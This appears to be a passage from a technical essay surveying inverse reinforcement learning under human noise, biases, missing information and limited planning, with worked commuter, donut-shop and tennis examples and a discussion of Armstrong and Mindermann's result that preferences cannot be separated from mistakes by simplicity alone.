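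In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong σ affects their Bayesian method, QVIRL. They simulated demonstrators on small grids at four noise levels, from nearly random to nearly perfect, and ran the method on each kind of demonstrator with each of the four levels as its assumption. They used 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and measured how much probability the learner put on the best action compared with the demonstrator. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the true one. With more data, the correct setting mattered more, though assuming slightly too much noise was still safer than assuming too little.

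That advice is useful for building an imitator. But the simulated demonstrators did follow the softmax rule, and the test scored predictions of the best action rather than the size of the rewards, which is what σ distorts. Bajgar and colleagues note that most current Bayesian methods need the designer to supply the noise level, and they leave estimating it from the demonstrations to future work. In their main experiments, they gave QVIRL the same noise level that had generated the data.

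### The second bus

The inferred gap also depends on how the analyst counts the options. Suppose people split evenly between driving and taking the bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue, and 50% of people go by car, 25% by red bus and 25% by blue bus. An analyst who treats these as three options and fits softmax with σ = 1 concludes that the car is better than either bus by log(0.50/0.25) ≈ 0.69, a preference that nobody has. The formula also makes bad predictions. If the three options are equally good, it gives each a third, so it predicts that painting the buses reduces the share of people who drive from half to a third.

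Matějka and McKay trace this objection to Gérard Debreu, who made it in 1960, and show that it doesn't apply to their own model, in which people who know that two options are the same can ignore one of them. In the economists' account, the assumption that the ε terms are independent fails, because whatever makes someone want a bus this morning applies to both colours. If the randomness comes from errors, however, the formula might be right. Someone who presses a button carelessly on a ticket machine is more likely to buy a bus ticket when two of the three buttons are for buses.

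The problem is worse in robotics, where the options are paths through space and almost every path has near-duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed an early remedy, which divides each option's softmax score by a measure of how many similar options surround it:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summing over all paths ξ′

Here R is the reward of a path ξ, and s is the similarity of two paths, which the researchers computed from their features. If the two buses count as identical and the car as unlike either, each bus has a crowding of 2 and the car has a crowding of 1. Equal rewards then give the car a probability of 50% and each bus 25%, as they should.

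Bobu and colleagues tested the idea online with 77 people. One group could go around an obstacle by a path on the left or by its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% went left. For another group, the researchers added two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. Softmax predicted that 23% of this group would go left, LESS predicted 47.5%, and 41% did. That result differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one, though the second group had only 37 people, too few to show that LESS is right rather than just closer.

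The gain is less certain for inferring rewards. In simulations, each method recovered the reward better when the simulated people chose by that method's rule, so switching to LESS makes the inference worse if people actually follow softmax. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people show a robot arm how to carry a mug, and measured how much the inferred reward changed when they compared the demonstration with a different random sample of alternative paths. LESS gave steadier results than softmax from a single demonstration in two of the three tasks, but softmax was steadier when they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. The researchers couldn't tell which method was more accurate, since nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

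### Two groups that pass for one indifferent person

Pooling people's choices can also make strong, opposing preferences look like indifference. Suppose half of all drivers take the motorway on 95% of mornings and the other half on 5%. The pooled share is 50%, so the fitted gap is 0, yet every driver has a gap of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 in favour of one route or the other (with σ = 1). A council that relied on the pooled reward would expect few complaints when it closed the back road. If the first group makes up 60% of drivers instead, the share is 59% and the gap is 0.36, a mild preference for the motorway that no driver has.

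A record distinguishes the two populations only if it shows who made each trip. An indifferent driver who took the motorway yesterday has a 50% chance of taking it today. In the mixed population, a driver who took it yesterday has a 0.95² + 0.05² chance, or about 90%.

The standard economic model usually assumes that each ε is independent of the last one, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption that economists make for the sake of computation. Lasting differences between drivers violate this assumption, even if they are called "unseen rewards". If a driver loves quiet roads, that preference affects the driver's choice every morning, so the ε's are not independent even though the analyst can't see why.

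### Reasons that never reached the record

People in a pool may also want the same thing but choose differently because they know different things. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who use blood pressure to choose between two treatments. The quarter of patients with low blood pressure get Treatment A, and the rest get Treatment B. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, conventional IRL assigns B a higher reward (by log 3 ≈ 1.10, with σ = 1) and implies that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. In fact, neither treatment is better overall, and no doctor made a mistake.

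Benac and colleagues can't recover the missing observations, so they estimate how much would have to be missing for the doctors to look nearly optimal. Their method first fits one reward to everybody by ordinary IRL and holds it fixed. Then, for each patient or trip, it finds the smallest adjustments to that reward that make the recorded actions look like good choices. Large adjustments suggest that a lot of relevant information is missing.

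In simulated navigation, where the researchers knew what they had hidden, the adjustments were larger when more information was hidden. Their size was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed one turn, 1.1 when one hidden fact governed two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts governed two turns. The researchers then applied the method to real intensive-care records of doctors treating low blood pressure. With all the recorded variables, ordinary IRL matched 63.2% of the doctors' actions, and the adjustments (size 5.63) raised this to 89.4%. With only the time as input, the adjustments were more than twice as large, at 13.66. Adding variables that carry little information about treatment barely reduced this (13.56), so the size of the adjustments doesn't simply reflect the number of variables.

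The method fits the adjustments to the same actions they are meant to explain, so the rise from 63.2% to 89.4% doesn't show that the doctors had good reasons. Enough adjustment could make even random choices look justified. The whole approach assumes that the doctors are nearly optimal. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors' expertise, and they trust the doctors. Someone auditing the hospital for bad decisions could hardly start from that assumption.

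### Features the demonstrator wasn't watching

A single σ also implies that people are equally careful about everything they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) drop that assumption in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. In their example, someone repeatedly shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care how close it gets, or they may care but have had too much else to think about.

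Their model gives each feature φᵢ of a path τ its own attention level βᵢ, alongside the weight θᵢ that the person really puts on it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

The demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. An important feature that gets little attention can look the same as an unimportant one that gets a lot, and when βᵢ is zero the demonstrations contain no information about θᵢ. Unequal attention therefore distorts the ratios between weights, which could still be recovered when σ was unknown. If the driver who values an hour at £30 gives tolls only a quarter of the attention they give to minutes, the fitted weight on a pound shrinks from −1 to −0.25, and the driver appears to value an hour at £120.

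Features that people control tend to vary little between demonstrations, so Merker and colleagues' method searches for features that vary a lot. It names the uncertain feature to the person and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it refits the reward, it weights the new demonstrations more heavily than the old ones on that feature. If the scene contains irrelevant objects, a language model first screens out features that a typical person wouldn't care about. This reduces the number of questions, but a person with an unusual concern may never be asked about it.

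They tried the questions on 12 people teaching a real robot arm. Naming the neglected feature before the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best paths. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. The improvement is small, and it reflects the explanation and the reweighting combined, since the other two conditions didn't get the reweighting. The researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered, including the distance to the laptop, so the study shows that a question can draw out a concern people already have. They didn't test whether the method can recognise someone who doesn't care about the laptop but might start steering around it just because the robot asked.

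## Mistakes that repeat: false beliefs, impatience and limited planning

Random mistakes do limited harm to an inferred reward because, under the softmax rule, people still take the action they value most more often than any other. But someone who keeps making the same mistake may take some other action more often.

Suppose a commuter loses 1 for every minute of driving, as before, but believes that the motorway jams on half of all mornings, when it really jams on a quarter. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the motorway seems to the commuter to be worth 0.9 × (½ × −5 + ½ × −25) = −13.5, against −10.8 for the back road, so the commuter takes the motorway on only 6% of mornings. An analyst who assumes that the commuter knows the true odds sees the commuter nearly always pick the route that takes longer on average. The weight that fits these choices is +1.5 per minute, so the commuter appears to enjoy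 driving.

Watching for longer only makes the analyst surer of the wrong answer. The standard error of the weight falls from about 0.23 after 100 mornings to about 0.02 after 10,000, but the estimate approaches +1.5 rather than −1.

The assumption behind this error, which economists call "rational expectations", is that people's beliefs about where their actions lead match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong identifying assumption. It is convenient because the analyst can estimate those probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs.

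### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues built a planner that can have false beliefs and can also be impatient in a way that makes it abandon its plans. The impatience is hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of the same reward now, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44, which beats the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person takes the $100 instead. A constant discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every extra day, however distant the reward is.

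What the person does next depends on whether they see the change of mind coming. A naive planner assumes that their later self will rank the options as they do now. A sophisticated planner predicts the later self correctly. Both value an action by

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

and they differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. The naive planner predicts it with the delay at d + 1. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, which is the delay that will apply when the moment comes.

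In the paper's running example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's behaviour looks irrational whichever place she prefers, because an identical donut shop is closer to where she started.

Each place brings one reward on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be delicious now and regrettable afterwards. To see how this produces both routes, let donuts bring 6 and then −5, a total of 1, and let the café bring 2 and then 4, a total of 6. With k = 1:

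| | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the shop on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 2 | 0.75 | – |
| Donut shop on the way | 3 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Café by the short route | 5 | 0.90 | 1.67 |
| Café by the detour | 6 | 0.79 | – |

At the start, the café by the short route is the best option, and Alice expects to get there. At the door of the donut shop, donuts are worth twice as much to her as the café. Beth knows that she would end up with donuts if she took the short route, and at the start they are worth only 0.50 to her, so she takes the detour.

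To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues work backwards from the route a person takes. They describe the person by the reward they get from each place, their beliefs about what is open, their type (naive, sophisticated or free of time inconsistency), k, and the noise level. They start by treating every combination on a grid of these values as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations that make the observed route probable. Alice's route fits someone whose choices are very noisy or someone naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop.

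If a noodle shop is closed that day, Beth may also have taken her route because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The method outputs a joint distribution over her beliefs and rewards, which can represent several explanations at once. A high reward for noodles is likely if she strongly believed the shop was open. Otherwise, her route is no evidence of how much she wanted noodles.

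In a third example, the same person eats donuts in two episodes and reaches the café in one, by taking the detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that this person prefers the café. Without time inconsistency, the same method infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. But 0.59 is close to even odds, and it depends on the prior, rising if the prior makes high noise less likely. Saying that the person "prefers" the café also means adding up rewards without the discount, so the craving at the shop's door gets no extra weight.

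Alice and Beth are figures on a grid, so nobody could check the answers against their true preferences. Evans and colleagues used human judges as the standard, reasoning that people are experts at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier episodes that suggested a liking for the café, then rated explanations for one of the two routes. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, ahead of alternatives such as wanting variety.

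In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words. They had not seen the earlier episodes and did not know whether the walker knew which places were open. This time, people gave false beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations the same way, because temptation explains either route only within a narrow range of rewards.

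The third experiment showed 50 people the three episodes, in two of which the person ended up at the donut shop. Of the 50, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a reported margin of error of seven points. This suggests that many people do more than count visits, but because the margin includes an even split, the result doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café.

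### Eight biases in one equation

Temptation is one bias among many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put eight of them into a common form by altering the Bellman equation, which is the backward calculation of value for someone who always takes the best action:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Each bias changes one part of it.

| Part changed | Bias | Change |
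|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noise | A softmax-weighted average replaces the maximum |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | pⁿ replaces p, rescaled to add up to one, so a high n treats the likeliest outcome as certain |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | p × exp(ω(r + γV)) replaces p, rescaled; a positive ω inflates the odds of good outcomes |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Gains and losses both go through a logarithm, and losses count c times as much |
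| Sum | Caring about peaks | The larger of r and a weighted average of r and V replaces r + γV |
| Discounting | Myopia | γ is lower |
| Discounting | Short horizon | The calculation covers h steps and ignores everything after them |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

The commuter's false belief could come from pessimism, the bias in the third row. Pessimism of ω ≈ −0.061 is enough to make a one-in-four chance of a jam seem like an even chance. A pessimist's error also depends on the stakes, so the same person would misjudge the odds much less on a road where a jam adds only two minutes.

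Chan and colleagues tested the biases in 20 small, randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations carried a reward, and each reward had four possible sizes, giving 64 candidate reward functions. Simulated people with a known reward and a known bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner computed the exact Bayesian probability of every candidate. The learner was scored by log loss, −log P(true reward), where lower is better.

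When the learner treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could score worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, even though the behaviour contains information. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, the prior has a log loss of log 64 ≈ 4.16, while a learner that becomes confident in a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of 6.91. The assumed noise scale was also low (σ = 0.1), which made the learner less likely to attribute a surprising action to chance.

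One of their grid examples shows how the confidence arises. A short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of the grid because the reward at the top is too many steps away for them to take into account. A noisily rational person would go to the bottom only if the reward there was not much smaller than the one at the top, so the learner concludes this, even though the person's route contains no information about the top reward.

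The learner doesn't need an exact model to avoid this. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was enough to beat the noisily rational assumption. Confusing the two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. (How large an error a given gap in the model can cause is a separate question, as is whether the bias can be learned from the same data.)

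### Why a short-sighted driver reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make the reward easier to infer. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that let a correctly informed learner infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Optimism with ω = 3.16 helped most. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

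Their driving simulation shows where the extra information comes from. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are going at a speed of 0.8, while keeping to a target speed of 1.2. The learner must infer which of four weights the driver puts on the target speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about it. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if the weight is low, but tries to overtake the car in front by going off the road if the weight is high enough.

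| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Before seeing any behaviour, a learner choosing among four equally likely weights has a log loss of log 4 ≈ 1.386, so the far-sighted driver's behaviour gives almost no evidence about the weights. The other figures match what two distinguishable behaviours would give. If two weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, the expected loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. If three weights lead to one behaviour and one to the other, it is 0.824.

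A second method, which searches for a single best set of weights, gave similar results. Its estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the true weights for the driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.350 for the one who planned seven. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the search started from the true weights.

Noise can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational person always takes £1 over nothing and always takes £3 over nothing. Someone who chooses by the softmax rule, with σ = 1 and a reward of 1 per pound, takes the £1 73% of the time and the £3 95% of the time, so the frequencies show how much each is worth. In both cases the learner benefits only if it has the right model of the mistakes. In the driving test, its model included the driver's exact planning horizon.

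All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that nobody has access to a real person's true reward. Researchers could ask people what they want, but they would then need assumptions about the biases in the answers. The results therefore show how a known bias affects inference, but not which biases real drivers have. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, since short-sighted choices, such as leaving the road to overtake, can be more informative.

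### Tennis serves, where the reward is known

If the reward is known, an analyst can solve for the belief instead. Suppose we know that each minute of driving lowers the commuter's reward by exactly 1, and let q be the chance of a jam that the commuter assumes. The commuter then expects the motorway's reward to be 6.3 − 18q higher than the back road's. Using the motorway on 6% of mornings implies a difference of −2.7, so q must be ½.

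Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this for professional tennis players. The players' goal is unusually clear, since the server gets 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust (Rust worked on both papers) explain that the beliefs are identifiable because the reward is known and the researchers restricted the form the beliefs could take.

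A tennis player aims each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. Using a crowdsourced record of professional matches, the researchers estimated how often a serve in each direction lands in and how often the server then wins the rally, depending on the score and the direction of the previous two first serves. Game theory predicts that a player who mixes directions to stay unpredictable will win equally often with each, since otherwise the player would win more by using the better direction more often. In nine of the ten pairings of elite players examined most closely, the chances of winning a point clearly differed between directions.

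Small differences in the chance of winning a point add up over a game. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, the chance of winning the game rises from 50% to 62.3%. Rafael Nadal won about 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic. According to the estimates, he would have won 85.5% by always serving in the direction with the best chance of success on that serve. He would have won 91.6% by planning to the end of each point, and planning the whole game would have added nothing.

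So a player who has the odds right loses very little by looking only as far as the current point. Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost games mainly to wrong beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, and their attempts to explain the actual serves support this. They fitted three planners, which look ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the game, and estimated the beliefs separately for each. The planner that considers the whole game fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. For the others, it needed overly pessimistic beliefs to explain the serves. Andre Agassi won 87% of his service games against Pete Sampras, but the beliefs that would justify his serves under this planner imply that he should have won about 72%. The planner that looks to the end of the point fitted best in four pairings, and the one that looks only at the current serve in three. In the other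 two, a purely statistical description did better than all three planners.

The fitting procedure had to match both the directions of the serves and their results, so these "beliefs" are a compromise between the two rather than a direct measure of what a player thinks. The predicted gains assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, though a good receiver eventually would. Anderson and colleagues don't advise players to adopt the strategies they computed.

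The finding is in dispute. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates "conform remarkably closely to the theory". Anderson and colleagues think earlier tests missed the differences because they pooled serves regardless of the direction of previous ones. When they dropped that information from their own test, only two of the ten pairings still showed unequal chances of winning a point. A reviewer raised the possibility that players know things the data don't contain, such as an injury. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies use only public information and still win more often on average, so a player who knew more should have done at least as well.

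The assumed reward may also be wrong. A server who enjoys winning with a spectacular serve, or who wants to spare a sore shoulder, might knowingly choose a direction that wins less often, and this analysis would attribute that choice to a false belief. An analyst who assumed the server's beliefs were correct would instead infer that the server prefers that direction. The record of serves fits both explanations, so choosing between them depends on how sure we are that Nadal only wants to win.

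### People who are still learning

Some mistakes fade as people gain experience. Someone with a new streaming subscription may try several genres before learning that they like thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who is still learning what they like. The learner sees the reward of each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions.

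The answer depends on how the person learns. One assumption is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that the total reward they miss by not always taking the best action grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so their average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In a problem with a single situation, the observer can then assign a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total loss is at most f(T), someone who acted on these guesses would lose at most 1 + f(T). With several situations, the same strategy applied in each one loses at most f(T) plus the number of situations.

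This identifies only the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to recover the sizes of the rewards from a no-regret learner. In their proof, a learner takes the same action every time. This learner has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good, so the observer can't tell the two cases apart, however long the record is. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers may hate comedies or like them just as much.

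The other assumption is that the learner chooses by the softmax rule, using reward estimates that approach the true values over time. The observer can then use the log π reward, calculated from the learner's choices so far. In a problem with only one situation, this reward is correct up to a constant because there are no future rewards for it to include. If the learner's total error grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero.

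Suppose our viewer's true reward gap between thrillers and comedies is 2, which with σ = 1 means choosing thrillers on 88% of evenings. For the first 20 evenings, the viewer doesn't know this and picks at random. The gap inferred from the overall frequencies is about 1.42 after 100 evenings and 1.93 after 1,000. The error caused by the early random choices shrinks as data accumulates, unlike the error caused by the commuter's false belief.

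The learner's mistakes disappear over time because the theorem assumes that the learner's estimates converge on the truth. A commuter who rarely takes the motorway has few chances to discover that it is usually clear, and may never learn this. The error bound also becomes weak when the learner hardly ever takes some action. With several situations, the observer recovers only the value Q of each action, up to a constant in each situation, and not the reward itself.

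Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave some questions open. For example, they offer only conjectures about whether the observer can closely match a softmax learner's eventual policy. They prove theorems rather than run tests on people, and they acknowledge that the softmax assumption does not capture the limits on human reasoning.

### How far ahead real people plan

Those limits include how many steps ahead a person thinks. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that planning depth varies within one person. For example, people plan fewer steps ahead under time pressure, and the prospect of a large loss can make them stop considering a line of action. A low discount factor describes limited planning badly. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away still counts for about a thousandth of its size,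 so a big enough reward can decide the choice. Someone who thinks three steps ahead doesn't work out what happens at step ten, and relies on a rough sense of how good the position will be.

Kim and colleagues build differing planning depths into AIRL, an adversarial method meant to separate a reward from the dynamics. Their version trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over its own number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward beyond them. After training, a separate network assigns a probability to each planning depth based on the current situation, using the probabilities that best explain what people did.

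The researchers applied the method to 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The policies had planning horizons of 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds for drivers. The researchers kept 8 of the 40 street layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios out of the fitting. In these, the model's most likely action matched the person's 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for ordinary AIRL.

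A mixture of several policies is more flexible than a single policy, so better predictions don't by themselves show that people plan to these depths. The researchers also found that measures based on the inferred depths correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and of acting on impulse. This is some separate evidence, but it is only an indirect check on how far ahead someone was thinking at a particular kerb.

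Planning depth can be inferred only in situations where people who plan to different depths would act differently, just as the weight on speed could be inferred only from the short-sighted driver. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) therefore looks for the environments that reveal the most about a person's planning limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to biases in what people pay attention to.

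Allowing for limited planning gave better forecasts of what the pedestrians and drivers did next, but Kim and colleagues report that the reward their method learned was consistent with the one from ordinary AIRL. The gain in accuracy is therefore of little use for learning what those people wanted.

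## Whether preferences and mistakes can be learned together

The learners that corrected for impatience or short-sightedness could do so because a researcher had specified which bias to look for. Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes people make, so it would be useful to learn the mistakes and the preferences from the same demonstrations. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why this is hard. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. These dates are consistent with the student having underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but also with the student having overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

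Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, even for an analyst who prefers simple explanations.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. To keep things simple, the person always does the same thing in the same situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p is any function that takes in a reward function r and returns a policy:

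π = p(r)

The planner covers everything between what a person wants and what they do, including skill, false beliefs and impatience. The analyst knows the policy π and has to split it into the planner p and the reward r.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

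Observing the person under different dynamics doesn't separate preferences from mistakes, though it could often remove the smaller ambiguity left by potential shaping. New dynamics only add entries to the policy π, and a planner that returns π regardless of the reward can return the longer π too.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy. For a commuter who always chooses the motorway, the three explanations are as follows.

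| Planner | Reward for motorway | Reward for back road | Why the commuter takes the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "motorway" for every reward | 0 | 0 | The reward plays no part |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 is more than 0 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 is less than 0 |

All three predict the commuter's choices perfectly, but a navigation app that maximised the reward would behave differently under each. With the indifferent planner's reward, any route is as good as any other. With the greedy planner's reward, the app stays on the motorway even if roadworks jam it every day. With the anti-greedy planner's reward, it always takes the back road.

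### How much a wrong reward can cost

A cautious designer might give up on finding the true reward and look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for agents with a corrupted reward signal, to show that there is a limit to this. The regret of a policy π under a reward r is the value it gives up compared with the best policy, Reg(π, r) = V\*(r) − V(π, r). Whatever policy the designer chooses:

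max over r of Reg(π, r) ≥ ½ × max over r and π′ of Reg(π′, r)

For every policy, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward. This follows from comparing a reward r with its negative, −r. Under r, the policy's loss is the gap between it and the best policy. Under −r, the ranking reverses, so its loss is the gap between it and the policy that was worst under r. These two gaps add up to the whole range from worst to best, so at least one of them is half the range or more.

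If one of the commuter's routes is worth 1 and the other −1, an app that always picks the motorway might lose 2 every morning compared with taking the better route. An app that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever route is better, and no app can guarantee a smaller average loss.

This is a worst case, and the bad reward need not be likely. A designer who has reason to think some rewards are more plausible than others, most obviously because of simplicity, can still do better.

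### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true reward

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose among them by favoring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether favoring simplicity would also make it possible to infer rewards. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

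They prove that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. In the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives π. A few more lines of code turn π into the indifferent planner, and a reward of zero adds almost no code. Another few lines produce the greedy explanation, whose reward function runs π and returns 1 if the action matches. If these additions never take more than c bits, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest.

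They also prove that every explanation, made up of a planner p and a reward r, has a mirror image of similar length. Let −p be the planner that does with r what p does with −r. Then −p(−r) = p(r), so negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, a commuter who maximises "minus the minutes of driving" takes the same route as one who minimises "the minutes of driving". The first description fits someone who dislikes driving and is good at avoiding it, while the second would also fit someone who loves driving but always picks the route with the least of it. The descriptions are about equally long, but an app that maximised the second commuter's reward would take the longest route it could find.

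Both proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, where c is low enough to satisfy intuition, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an old open problem. The size of c matters because, if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits makes it about a million times less likely. A conference reviewer raised this in 2018 about the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and asked for an upper bound on c, but the final version gives no number.

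The remaining step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that any "reasonable" decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about who is being irrational and when, is well above the minimum complexity. They can't state this formally, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would come close to solving the whole problem. They offer three arguments:

- A reasonable planner has to specify the exact size of every bias. Hearing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, for example, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
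- Judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to well-known gambling puzzles, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument.
- People have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years and haven't found one.

These are good reasons to think that a reasonable decomposition is complex. But for the conjecture to hold, the decomposition must be more complex than the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour, and that program must be very long too. The program might even derive the behaviour from what the person wants and how they pursue it, much as the shortest description of the planets' positions uses the law of gravity. In that case the true explanation would be about as simple as any other.

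The best answer to this objection is that a reasonable decomposition implies a regret for every situation, which amounts to a full list of the person's mistakes. For the degenerate pairs, the list contains either no mistakes or the same one at every step. The true decomposition therefore needs extra information, unless a short program could derive the real list from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists. Even if one does, a simplicity prior still wouldn't reliably favour the true reward over its negative.

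Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it contains.

### Assumptions that practical methods already make

No working method searches through every possible planner. Assuming the softmax rule excludes the indifferent planner, because softmax choices always depend on the reward. Changing the sign of both the reward and the noise scale σ leaves every choice probability the same, since exp(−Q/−σ) = exp(Q/σ), so the same choices also fit a planner that tends to avoid what it wants. Analysts exclude that solution by requiring σ to be positive. This requirement comes from their assumption that people tend to go towards what they want, not from the data.

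Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. It concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply it. Their result isn't a problem for imitation, because every compatible pair of planner and reward gives the same policy. One of the conference reviewers likewise noted that existing methods don't guarantee the true reward but still "produce close enough performances". But restricting the planner helps with inferring preferences only if the restriction correctly separates what people want from the mistakes they make.

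A short post, *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, shows that even a few candidate explanations can be impossible to tell apart by their predictions. Suppose people hear a number s and then say what they would pay for an item. On average they offer ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s, which is $33.75 after hearing 60 and $23.75 after hearing 20. Perhaps the item is worth $25 to them and the number distorts their answer. Or perhaps its worth to them really does vary with the last number they heard, and they report it correctly apart from some noise. The predictions are the same whether the ¼ × s term belongs to the planner, as a bias, or to the reward, as a preference. A shopping assistant would pay at most $25 under the first explanation, but up to $33.75 under the second if the person had just heard 60.

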